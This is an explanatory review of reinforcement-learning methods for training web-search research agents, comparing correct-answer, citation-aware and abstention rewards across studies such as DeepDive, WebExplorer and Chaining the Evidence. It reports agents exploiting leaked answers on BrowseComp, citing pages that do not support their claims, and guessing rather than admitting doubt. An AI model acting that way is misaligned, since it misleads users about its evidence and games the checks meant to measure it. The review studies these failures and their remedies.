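However, when Lu and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each question, the answers that took fewer tool calls tended to be more accurate. They suggest that the agent stops early when it has found a convincing answer and keeps going when it is unsure. Picking the answer that took the fewest calls scored 24.8% on the BrowseComp sample, compared with 18.8% for picking the most common answer and 12.0% for a single attempt. GRPO therefore reinforces stopping early if the shorter attempts in a group are the correct ones.

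Limits on length also favor shorter searches. A model can take in only so much text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every page the agent reads fills part of the window, and an attempt that runs out of space before answering gets no reward. Liu and colleagues raised their limits as the searches grew, from 64,000 tokens and 50 turns to 96,000 tokens and 75 turns, then to 128,000 tokens and 100 turns.

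The Tongyi team tested the effect of the limit by training three versions of its model, with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, on questions chosen to be moderately difficult for the 64,000-token version. During training, average response length rose in the 64,000-token version, stayed level in the 48,000-token version and fell in the 32,000-token version. Rewards increased for all three and were highest for the 64,000-token version. According to the team, many of the questions initially took more than 32,000 tokens to solve, so the most restricted version could earn rewards only by finding ways to solve them using fewer tokens.

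The Tongyi team found that training on every failed attempt was unstable and could eventually make the model collapse, so it excluded some failures, including attempts that hit the length limit without giving an answer. This removes a direct penalty on long searches, but if the limit is tight, the model still has only short successes to learn from.

Longer searches also make training more expensive. WebExplorer has roughly 12,000 reinforcement learning questions. With eight attempts per question and at least 11 tool calls per attempt, one pass over them takes more than a million calls. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen and colleagues compared training on the live web with training on a local collection of web pages. Search fees were $4,548 on the live web and $17.52 with the local collection, and the resulting agents performed equally well.

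### What imitation and reinforcement learning each contribute

For WebExplorer, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 13,000 successful trajectories from a commercial model. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the average number of tool calls per attempt rose from about 11 to more than 16. The average trajectory grew to over 40,000 tokens, most of them from text returned by the tools. Accuracy on BrowseComp doubled over the same period.

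| Model | BrowseComp before training, with tools | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebExplorer-8B | not reported | 7.9% | 15.7% |
| DeepDive-9B | 0.6% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| DeepDive-32B | 1.3% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | not reported | not reported | 43.4% |

Liu and colleagues describe a strong correlation between tool use and performance. But both rose during a single training run in which the developers were also relaxing the limits, and the model may also have been learning to write better queries. The run therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from searching for longer.

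DeepDive offers more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues tested its imitation-only and fully trained 32B versions with different caps on the number of tool calls. The fully trained version was clearly better only when the cap was 16 or higher. Much of its gain from reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on being allowed a long search.

Most of DeepDive's persistence came from imitation, though. On the 266-question sample, fine-tuning increased the average number of turns from 1.5 to 32.7, and reinforcement learning increased it only to 36.3. Accuracy rose from 1.9% to 7.5% after fine-tuning and to 12.0% after reinforcement learning. Imitation accounts for about 90% of the increase in search length but only a little over half of the gain in accuracy. The redundancy penalty probably limited the increase in length during reinforcement learning, so a plain correct-answer reward might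 have contributed more.

Reinforcement learning also raised DeepDive's 32B model to the level of the model it had learned to imitate. That model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 14.7% on the full BrowseComp with Lu and colleagues' tools. After only fine-tuning on Claude's example trajectories, the 32B model had scored well below this.

The difficulty of the questions mattered at this stage. When Lu and colleagues used the older, easier HotpotQA questions for reinforcement learning, the number of turns barely changed, at 33.2, and accuracy on the sample reached only 9.2%, compared with 12.0% for their own questions. That gap is about seven questions and could be chance, but their own questions also gave better results on all three of the other benchmarks they used.

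A third set of questions worked even better. With help from OpenAI's o3, human annotators wrote about 3,000 questions in English and a few hundred in Chinese, using BrowseComp's subject areas. Reinforcement learning on these questions raised the 32B model's BrowseComp score from 11.4% to 22.2%. Some of this improvement may come from the questions' resemblance to the test, although Lu and colleagues found almost no overlapping text.

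The same training raised the score by only half a point on SEAL-0, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues describe as testing how well an agent chooses among differing search results. An agent writing the heat pump report would need this ability when an installer and a consumer group disagree. Reinforcement learning also did little for the 9B version of DeepDive, whose scores fell slightly on two of the four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model was too small to reason well enough or that it overfitted to the synthetic questions. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the even smaller WebExplorer gained nearly eight points on BrowseComp.

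Persistence can also go too far. Lu and colleagues report that DeepDive-32B tends to "over-search", which they attribute to training mainly on difficult questions.

### Transfer to academic questions

Liu and colleagues also tested WebExplorer on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, many of them in science and mathematics. It scored 17.3%, which they present as evidence of strong generalization because its training questions came from Wikipedia topics.

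Reinforcement learning accounted for only 1.3 points of that score, since the model already scored 16.0% after fine-tuning. It added 7.8 points on BrowseComp and 10.7 on its Chinese counterpart. Fine-tuning may have helped more, but we can't tell without a score for the untrained Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues' claim that WebExplorer beat earlier models four times its size holds for three of them, but a fourth, AFM-32B, scored higher in their own results, at 18.0%.

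Even a large gain on Humanity's Last Exam would be weak evidence of how well an agent writes reports. The exam has short answers that a judge can compare with a key, so success on it shows transfer to new subjects within the same kind of task.

### The Tongyi DeepResearch recipe

Tongyi DeepResearch scored nearly three times as high on BrowseComp as WebExplorer or the original DeepDive. It starts from an open model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active for any given token. The team trained it in four stages:

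- In *mid-training*, the model continues to practice predicting the next token, as in its original training, but on large amounts of synthetic text about planning, reasoning, decisions and tool use. The team argues that an ordinary model otherwise has to learn how to act as an agent and how to follow instructions at the same time.
- In *fine-tuning*, it imitates filtered trajectories from strong open models. Some show the full history of the search, while others show only the question, a running summary and the latest tool result. The second format teaches the model to keep going when the full history would not fit in its context window.
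- In *reinforcement learning*, it trains on the correct-answer reward. The team subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so with 2 of 8 attempts correct the advantages are roughly +0.75 and −0.25.
- In *merging*, the team averages the parameters of several versions of the model that have different strengths.

The technical report describes the agent's last action as writing an in-depth report for the user, but the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

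The team concludes that good data and a stable environment matter more to reinforcement learning than the choice of algorithm. An unreliable search service can cause a good attempt to fail, and the attempt then gets the same reward as if the agent had made a bad decision. The team therefore put software between the agent and its tools to store earlier results, retry failed calls and switch to a backup service. For quick experiments, it used an offline copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web.

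Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, close to the 51.5% scored by OpenAI's deep research agent, and 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, ahead of OpenAI's 26.6%. The team gives no benchmark scores for the model before reinforcement learning, so these results cannot be credited to the correct-answer reward alone. The model also started from a larger base than WebExplorer, went through an extra training stage, and had tools for running code and searching academic papers.

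### BrowseComp scores in late 2026

Leading models have since scored far higher. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Open models have reached similar scores, with the benchmark tracker Steel.dev listing 91.2% for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Another tracker, LLMReference, lists 78.5% for the much smaller Ornith-1.5-122B in a November 2026 entry.

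The top scores are too close to rank. With 1,266 questions, a score near 91% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

They also depend on how much searching the developers allow. According to Steel.dev, Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens per question, with its history condensed whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. Tongyi DeepResearch was limited to a context of 128,000 tokens and 128 tool calls. When the Tongyi team ran several copies of its agent in parallel and had another model combine their findings, the agent's score rose from 43.4% to 58.3% with no further training.

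Agents sometimes reach correct answers in ways the test was meant to exclude. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more "unintended solutions". In a multi-agent version of the test, the check flagged 11 such cases. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly.

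## What a correct-answer reward cannot tell apart

A correct-answer reward depends only on the final answer, so an agent that finds a leaked answer earns the same reward as one that works the answer out. Critics of short-answer training base much of their argument on this.

### The indifference argument

Divide what an agent writes at the end of an attempt into two parts. Let a be the final answer, and let z be everything around it, including the explanation, the citations, the structure and any admission of doubt. If a* is the stored answer, the reward is

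R(a, z) = 1 if a = a*, and 0 otherwise.

The reward does not depend on z, so R(a, z) = R(a, z′) for any two versions z and z′. A reader may find one version far more useful, but the reward does not directly train the model to produce it.

Suppose three of eight attempts at the Brandvold question give the right name. One attempt confirmed all four clues and linked to a page for each. Another confirmed only the clue about the Olympic sibling. The third guessed the name and cited a page that does not mention Brandvold. Under GRPO all three get the same advantage, about +1.29, so the update reinforces the shortcut and the fabricated citation as much as the careful checking. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang and colleagues describe both faults and add a reward for cited evidence to correct them.

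The argument is weaker for what the agent does before it answers. Over thousands of questions, an agent that confirms every clue will be right more often than one that confirms a single clue, so a correct-answer reward encourages checking when checking changes the result. The only behavior it neither encourages nor discourages is behavior that doesn't affect the chance of a correct answer.

An explanation written after the answer is a clear case. Let π(z | a) be the probability that the model writes z once it has given answer a, and let ∇ stand for the direction in which training would move the model's parameters. The average push on the explanation is

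R(a) × Σ π(z | a) ∇ log π(z | a) = R(a) × ∇ Σ π(z | a) = R(a) × ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible explanations. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change, and the pushes cancel. They cancel only on average, though. A single update is based on a few attempts and can make the explanations a little better or worse by chance.

Some evidence suggests that agents trained this way neglect what the reward leaves out. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark covering 28,493 records of search agents at work on seven question-answering benchmarks. The paper found that agents trained with reinforcement learning were very good at gathering evidence but poor at reasoning from it, and that accuracy scores alone did not show this difference. *DoGBench* (2026), citing SeekBench, reports that these agents answered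 before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. This fits the indifference argument, but a high rate after training does not show that training caused it, since untrained models may also answer too early.

### Elimination and synthesis

Short-answer questions and reports also call for different ways of combining evidence. In the Brandvold question, successive clues narrow 500 engineers to 22, then 4, then 1. The agent can then ignore the other 499. If two biographies give different birth years for an engineer, the agent only has to decide whether that engineer stays on the list.

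An agent writing the heat pump report has no list of candidate answers to narrow down. Suppose the house needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year and electricity costs 25p per kWh. An installer assumes on its website that the pump delivers four units of heat per unit of electricity, which puts the running cost at £750 a year. A consumer group assumes 2.5 units, which puts it at £1,200. The gas boiler costs about £800 a year to run. An agent that kept only one of the two estimates would tell the homeowner either that the pump saves about £50 a year or that it costs about £400 more.

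Both figures could be right, because a heat pump is less efficient when it supplies old, small radiators, which need hotter water. A good report would keep both figures, explain why they differ, and tell the homeowner to have the radiators checked. Eliminating either figure would remove the disagreement that a useful answer depends on.

Both tasks still require the agent to write queries, read pages, judge whether a page supports a statement, follow leads between pages, and change its approach when a search stalls. For the report, it must also weigh sources that disagree and arrange the material for a reader. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It says the hard part of finding one hidden answer is working out the next query from earlier results, while the hard part of a survey is comparing what many searches returned.

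Some evaluations now directly measure how a system handles disagreement between sources. *MiroEval* (2026) examines the research process and scores whether the system finds and resolves conflicts or leaves them unresolved in its report. A one-name answer doesn't show whether the system found or resolved any conflicts.

Short-answer training might still teach an agent to weigh sources, since trusting the wrong page leads to wrong answers. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested this in *EchoSpec* with questions whose answer appeared in one reliable Wikipedia passage. They added paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection and counted how often an agent abandoned an answer it had previously got right.

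With one false copy, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model switched to the false answer in 41.9% of cases, and with eight copies in 58.8%. After training with a correct-answer reward, it switched in 35.2% and 67.7% of cases, so it was misled less often by one copy but more often by eight. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training on a clean collection, where the first passage that states an answer is usually right and the model gains nothing by reading further. With eight copies, the agents followed the false claim in only 25% to 34% of cases when they had found the reliable passage, compared with 70% to 85% when they had not.

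A homeowner's research agent could have the same problem if dozens of installers' websites repeated one manufacturer's efficiency figure. The untrained model was already easy to mislead, so most of the weakness existed before training, and the reward did not remove it.

### Why guessing pays

The clearest conflict between a correct-answer reward and good research concerns doubt. Sometimes an agent should abstain, which means saying that it could not find the answer. Let p be the chance that its best guess is right. Guessing earns p on average:

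p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Abstaining earns 0 because it does not match the stored answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the guess has any chance of being correct, however small.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer, and finds that most popular benchmarks are scored this way. In its example, SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost everything, but its error rate was above three quarters. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), points out that web search does not remove the incentive, because the scoring still rewards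 guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some information about the answer, whereas even a blind guess has a fair chance on a multiple-choice test. This limit matters little for a deep research agent, which usually has at least a few plausible candidates after dozens of searches.

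GRPO steadily pushes the model toward guessing, because an abstention's advantage can be negative or zero but never positive. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at a question abstain and one makes a lucky guess. The guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If the guess had been wrong, all eight attempts would have earned 0 and the model would have learned nothing from them.

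Yang and colleagues removed the evidence for some questions from the collection, so that abstaining was the right response, and told the model it could abstain. The untrained model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of correct-answer training, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

Before training, however, the model was not especially good at recognizing missing evidence. Every model that Yang and colleagues compared abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Training mostly removed a general caution that depended only weakly on whether the evidence was available.

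### Paying the agent to abstain

One remedy is to give partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns t, the agent should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is greater than t. For example, if t is 0.3 and all the engineers who fit the clues so far are equally likely, the agent should answer only when three or fewer remain.

| Clues confirmed | Engineers left | Chance that a guess is right | Better choice if abstaining earns 0 | Better choice if abstaining earns 0.3 |
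|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.2% | Guess | Abstain |
| 2 | 22 | 4.5% | Guess | Abstain |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | Guess | Abstain |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | Answer | Answer |

With four engineers left, the agent can also keep searching for the last clue and perhaps earn 1, instead of taking 0.3 now. It should continue if its chance of finding that clue is above 30%. A credit that is too large would make giving up more attractive than searching.

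A penalty for wrong answers has the same effect. If a wrong answer scores −L and abstaining scores 0, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 3 sets the same 75% threshold as a credit of 0.75.

GRPO's rescaling, which can magnify DeepDive's small penalty for repetitive queries, also distorts these thresholds. Yang and colleagues prove that in a group of eight attempts, with two abstentions and six wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 10. A penalty of 0.1 should make the model abstain only when p is below about 9%, but the model abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Subtracting the group's average without dividing, as the Tongyi team does, keeps the advantages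 in proportion to the penalty.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) studied the effect of giving search agents credit for abstaining. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a tool for searching Wikipedia. In the main setting, the model first imitated 5,000 trajectories from a stronger model and then trained with GRPO on 5,000 questions. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and an abstention earned a credit that the researchers varied.

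Fixed credits for abstaining worked badly without the imitation step. A credit of only 0.05 led the model to abstain on 99.9% of questions. Yang and colleagues' proof suggests that this happens because an untrained agent fails most questions, and when no attempt in a group is correct, even a tiny credit makes abstaining the highest-scoring attempt.

Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a separate credit for each question. It first estimates the model's success rate p on the question by running a version trained without any credit for abstaining. The basic credit is

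1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers call the "courage" factor. With γ at 0.2, the credit is about 0.02 for a question the model solves 90% of the time, 0.24 for one it solves 25% of the time, and 0.45 for one it almost never solves. During training, the program lowers the credit if the model abstains more often than these estimates predict, and raises it if the model abstains less often.

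The results below are averages over three benchmarks of multi-step Wikipedia questions. Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions the model chose to answer.

| Credit for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Set per question (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

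The per-question credit cut wrong answers from about 436 to 279 per 1,000 questions and reduced correct answers by only 23. Accuracy was about four points higher than with the fixed credit of 0.2, and precision was slightly higher. The researchers' combined measure of accuracy and precision rose from 55.6 to 58.5.

The model did not learn exactly when to answer. With a fixed credit of 0.8, its precision was 74.7%, but it would have been at least 80% if the model had answered only when it was at least 80% likely to be right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also favors moderate credits, which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

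It is unclear how far the AWA-RL result generalizes. When Yang and colleagues tested the released agent on their questions with missing evidence, it never abstained. They allowed it four searches per question, far fewer than the 20 turns in the original study, and this lower limit should have made it abstain more often. The original training also rewarded good citations, so credit for abstaining was not its only difference from ordinary correct-answer training.

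For a report, even a well-chosen credit for declining to answer addresses only part of the problem, because a single credit doesn't teach a model to vary its confidence from one sentence to the next. In the heat pump report, the model should state the purchase price firmly, give the running cost tentatively, and acknowledge what nobody can know without inspecting the radiators, rather than abstain from the whole report.

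### "Search is not research"

The Chinese AI company StepFun makes the broadest case against relying on short-answer questions. Its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent for writing reports and opens with the claim that search "is not equivalent to research". In StepFun's account, search starts from a well-specified query with a definite answer and succeeds if it retrieves the right information, while research also requires the agent to work out what the user needs, plan, compare sources, and combine the findings in a structured report.

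StepFun argues that developers who judge their agents by multi-step questions end up with "efficient web crawlers" that collect scattered facts but struggle to build a coherent, defensible argument. It blames this for fragmented information, broken chains of reasoning, and fabrication when the evidence is noisy.

The first skill that short-answer questions leave out is recognizing the user's intent. These questions state every condition the answer must meet. But the homeowner's request does not say whether the aim is to save money, cut emissions or replace a boiler that has just failed, and each aim calls for a different report. StepFun therefore wants agents to recognize needs the user has not stated.

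Planning also differs, because the clues in the Brandvold question already divide the work into parts and the agent mainly has to choose an order. StepFun defines planning as turning a vague or broad request into tasks the agent can carry out, and revising them as results come in. To produce examples, it has a language model take published surveys and financial reports and reconstruct a request and plan that could have led to each one.

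StepFun built a cross-source verification workflow that splits a passage into factual claims, decides which kind of source each claim needs, and checks each one against several sources. It then labels each claim supported, refuted or doubtful. A correct-answer reward has only two values, and an agent that honestly reports a doubtful result gets the lower one.

This description of how the tasks differ is persuasive, but it does not show that practice on one fails to help with the other. StepFun still trains on short-answer search questions alongside research requests. In its survey of earlier work, it also mentions DeepResearcher, an agent that showed planning, cross-source verification and self-reflection after reinforcement learning on the live web. Yang and colleagues list the same agent among those trained with rewards for correct final answers. At least some of the skills StepFun considers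 missing may therefore appear without being rewarded separately.

### The reply: the model can already write

Defenders of short-answer training can accept the indifference argument and still expect the training to improve reports. The model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and developers have usually taught it to follow instructions and write long answers. Given good sources on heat pumps, it can probably write a decent report, so short-answer training may only need to teach it to find such sources.

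Java and colleagues offer some support for this view. They divide deep research into assembling the claims that answer a request and writing a report from them. They regard the first task as the defining one and the second as a general writing problem that others can study separately. On their benchmark, which scores only the claims, the best commercial system in 2025 reached 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, so finding and combining information was still a bottleneck.

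Their division puts comparing and combining sources in the first task, so it does not fit the defenders' case perfectly. An agent trained on elimination gets better at finding claims but may get little practice reconciling them.

The EchoSpec results suggest that correct-answer training improves search. With eight copies of a false claim in the collection, the training raised the share of attempts that found the reliable passage from 7.1% to 15.9%. An agent that finds primary sources twice as often has better material for a report, even if it was never rewarded for using that material well.

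Defenders can also argue that the same network writes short answers and reports, so an update that makes it better at reading a page for one may help with the other. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* relies on a similar idea when it trains one model to both write and grade reports. It reports that models that write better reports also tend to be better graders, and argues that both tasks depend on understanding the request and the evidence. That correlation is weak support, since a stronger model is likely to be better at most things.

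A training signal can also bring out abilities that a model already has. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for an answer that was either correct or expressed uncertainty. The model could have earned this reward on every question by abstaining, but it abstained on only 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The paper explains that the model could already express uncertainty, and that the smallest change that earned the reward was to keep its confident answers and hedge the rest. If writing skill is equally well established, a few hundred steps of search training may leave most of it intact.

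Because a model uses the same parameters for different tasks, training on one task can also make it worse at another. Yang and colleagues did not include the questions with missing evidence in their correct-answer training, yet the model's behavior on them changed drastically. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of attempts that each end with a single name could become worse at explaining a disagreement at length. The reward does not determine whether such side effects will be good or bad.

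### What each side predicts

Strictly, the indifference argument implies only that a correct-answer reward will not improve reports directly. Critics who think the indirect effects are small expect report scores to stay about the same or fall. Defenders expect scores to rise along with search skill, at least until writing quality limits them. The two groups disagree most about the parts of a report that depend on more than finding facts.

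| Measured after short-answer training | Critics expect | Defenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Overall report score | Little change or a fall | A clear rise |
| Comprehensiveness | A small rise, because the agent finds more | The largest rise |
| Insight and treatment of disagreement | No rise | Some rise, because the model has better material |
| Accuracy of citations | No reliable change | Some rise, because the agent reads more sources |
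| Willingness to admit doubt | A fall | Little change if the original model had the habit |

A higher overall score would count against the strict version of the critics' view, but it would not show where the improvement came from. To find out, researchers could have one fixed model write a report from the pages the agent collected before training and another from the pages it collected after. If the later pages led to better reports, the agent had become better at searching. If the fixed model's reports were equally good but the agent's own reports had improved, the training must have changed how the agent uses or presents its evidence.

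## An experiment with one set of questions and two rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested some of these predictions in *Chaining the Evidence*. They trained the same models on the same short-answer questions, once with a reward for correct answers and once with a reward that also gives credit for intermediate facts backed by cited pages. They then tested the agents on search benchmarks and had them write reports for DeepResearch Bench.

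### The setup

The study used two open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both first learned to imitate 832 successful trajectories from GLM-4.6, a model made by Zhipu AI, where one of the researchers works. They then trained with reinforcement learning on the 2,234 questions that Lu and colleagues had set aside for this stage of DeepDive. Each model went through the questions three times, making eight attempts per question each time, or about 54,000 attempts in total. An attempt could use at most 64,000 tokens.

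Each attempt ends with an explanation that cites web pages, followed by the exact answer. The second reward, which Zhang and colleagues call citation-aware, depends on both the explanation and the answer. They call GRPO with this reward C-GRPO. For comparison, they also trained each model with E-GRPO, an earlier method that gives partial credit to wrong answers.

### How the citation-aware reward works

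Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple facts and marks the entities that the agent has to find. The Brandvold question has four hidden entities (the engineer, the city, the bridge and the sibling) and might break down into seven facts:

1. The engineer was born in the 1890s.
2. The engineer studied in the city.
3. The city is in Germany, on the Elbe.
4. The engineer designed the bridge.
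5. The bridge replaced a ferry between the world wars.
6. The engineer and the athlete are siblings.
7. The athlete competed at the Olympics.

These lists stay the same throughout training. After each attempt, a judge model and a short program check the explanation in three steps.

*Naming.* The judge notes which hidden entities appear by name in the explanation. If Brandvold's brother appears only as "a brother who rowed", facts 6 and 7 fail. The names do not have to match those used to generate the question, so the method also works on datasets that do not include the original names.

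*Citation.* The program collects everything the agent saw from the pages it cites, including search snippets. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining fact. The program reads at most 20 cited addresses, so an agent cannot raise its score by citing hundreds of pages. *To Answer or to Abstain* also used a citation reward, but discouraged this by subtracting a penalty for irrelevant citations.

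*Connection.* The program starts from the agent's answer and follows the supported facts from one entity to the next. The agent gets no reward for facts the program cannot reach. Suppose the agent cites a page showing that Dresden lies on the Elbe but none showing that Brandvold studied there. Fact 3 is supported, but it does not count because no supported fact links Dresden to Brandvold.

The fact score F is the share of facts that pass all three steps. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

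R = (1 − w) × C + w × C × F / F_max,

where F_max is the highest fact score in the group of attempts and w is the weight of the facts, set to 0.3. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the explanation cites its sources.

For example, a question might have ten facts and two correct attempts, one satisfying four facts and the other eight. If eight is the best in the group, the first attempt receives 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.4 / 0.8) = 0.85 and the second receives 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0. The correct-answer reward would give both attempts 1.

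The effect on training depends on how many attempts succeed, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

| Group of eight attempts | Advantages with the correct-answer reward | Advantages with the citation-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| One correct with 4 facts, one correct with 8 facts, six wrong | +1.73, +1.73, −0.58 | +1.54, +1.91, −0.57 |
| Four correct with 4 facts, four correct with 8 facts | 0 for all | −1.00 and +1.00 |

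When correct answers are rare, the two rewards give similar advantages. When the model always answers correctly, only the citation-aware reward still affects training, because it discourages poorly supported attempts. So questions that have become too easy remain useful for training the model to check its answers.

### Search scores at two context lengths

Zhang and colleagues tested each agent with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the same as during reinforcement learning, and again with 128,000. The averages in the table cover BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and two other sets of short-answer tasks, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA.

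| Model and training | BrowseComp, 64k | BrowseComp, 128k | Average of four, 64k | Average of four, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, imitation only | 12.2 | 20.5 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| 30B, correct-answer reward | 16.0 | 18.9 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| 30B, E-GRPO | 13.1 | 18.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| 30B, citation-aware reward | 17.9 | 24.8 | 38.2 | 43.0 |
| 4B, imitation only | 7.7 | 14.1 | 22.8 | 30.3 |
| 4B, correct-answer reward | 12.9 | 14.7 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
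| 4B, E-GRPO | 11.5 | 14.5 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| 4B, citation-aware reward | 13.9 | 17.5 | 32.8 | 36.6 |

At 64,000 tokens, the correct-answer reward clearly helped, raising the 30B model's BrowseComp score from 12.2 to 16.0. At 128,000 tokens, the same training lowered the score from 20.5 to 18.9. A drop of 1.6 points on 1,266 questions could be chance, but the lack of improvement is less likely to be, because the average across four benchmarks did not rise for either model size.

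Doubling the token limit raised the 30B imitation model's BrowseComp score by 8.3 points. The gain was 6.9 points after citation-aware training and only 2.9 points after correct-answer training. The 64,000-token limit during training cannot fully explain these differences, since it was the same for both rewards.

### Shortcuts learned in training

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. Under both rewards, the agents made fewer tool calls at first, as they learned to finish before running out of tokens. With the correct-answer reward, the number of calls then rose slightly before falling again. With the citation-aware reward, it kept rising after the initial decline, and the share of correct answers during training was slightly higher.

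A question from the training set shows how the agents differed. It starts from a charity that funds three health organizations and leads through a hospital, a city known for its stone buildings, a bus station and a highway to a scenic road. It then asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. The 30B agent trained with the correct-answer reward found the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, in 21 rounds by working on the last few clues. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul as possible cities, then left the city out of its explanation. The agent trained with the citation-aware reward took 41 rounds. It identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, named the charity, and cited pages for the whole chain.

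On a harder question from BrowseComp, the same habit led the first agent to a wrong answer. The question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, the first agent had not identified the spy. It guessed "American" and cited pages about a well-known American spy novelist. The second agent took 54 rounds to identify the spy as Nadezhda Ulanovskaya, a Soviet officer, and the journalist as Godfrey Blunden, an Australian. According to the question, however, the spy's husband had revealed himself to a group of foreign officers. The second agent noticed that its source described an old acquaintance instead, but cited the page anyway.

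Zhang and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate their argument, but they also counted pages and facts for the 30B agents on a set of BrowseComp questions that all the agents had solved within 64,000 tokens.

| Average per question | Imitation only | Correct-answer reward | Citation-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Facts with all entities named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
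| Facts also supported by cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Facts also connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Facts in the question | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The indifference argument implies that a correct-answer reward leaves explanations unchanged on average. In this experiment, they got somewhat worse. A likely reason is that checking a clue uses tokens. If the agent can already guess the answer, more checking has no benefit and risks running out of tokens.

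The rise with the citation-aware reward is less surprising, since the table reports the same behavior that the reward trains. The rise was also modest, and even the best agent connected only about half of the facts to its answer.

Rewarding correct answers does not always shorten searches. Lu and colleagues used the same 2,234 questions with a tighter limit of 51,200 tokens and a penalty for repetitive queries, and their 32B agent searched slightly longer after training. They started from a different model and trained it to imitate a different teacher, so how an agent searches at the start may determine whether the reward lengthens or shortens its searches.

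### Which parts of the reward matter

Zhang and colleagues trained other versions of the 4B model to see which parts of the reward were necessary. The scores below are for 128,000 tokens.

| Version of the reward | BrowseComp | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 (correct-answer reward) | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| Weight 0.1 | 13.0 | 30.8 |
| Weight 0.3 | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| Weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 32.4 |
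| Weight 0.3, without the naming step | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| Weight 0.3, without the connection step | 15.1 | 31.9 |
| Weight 0.3, with fact credit for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 27.1 |

Removing the connection step lowered scores by almost five points on average. Without it, the agents learned to find entities that fit single facts but had nothing to do with the answer. The weight also needs to be moderate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger one distracts the model from finding the answer. They compared the weights on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so their choice of 0.3 may make the method look slightly better than it is.

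People reviewed the judge's decisions on ten trajectories and agreed with 97.7% of the 128 about entities and 95.1% of the 164 about facts.

The worst version gave credit for facts even when the answer was wrong, and it scored below the imitation model. This credit can do so much damage because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose no attempt in a group of eight is correct. Four run out of tokens and receive 0, while four give a well-cited wrong answer and receive 0.3. The wrong answers then get an advantage of +1, the same as correct answers get when half the group is right. According to Zhang and colleagues, groups with few correct attempts and many overlong ones are common early in training.

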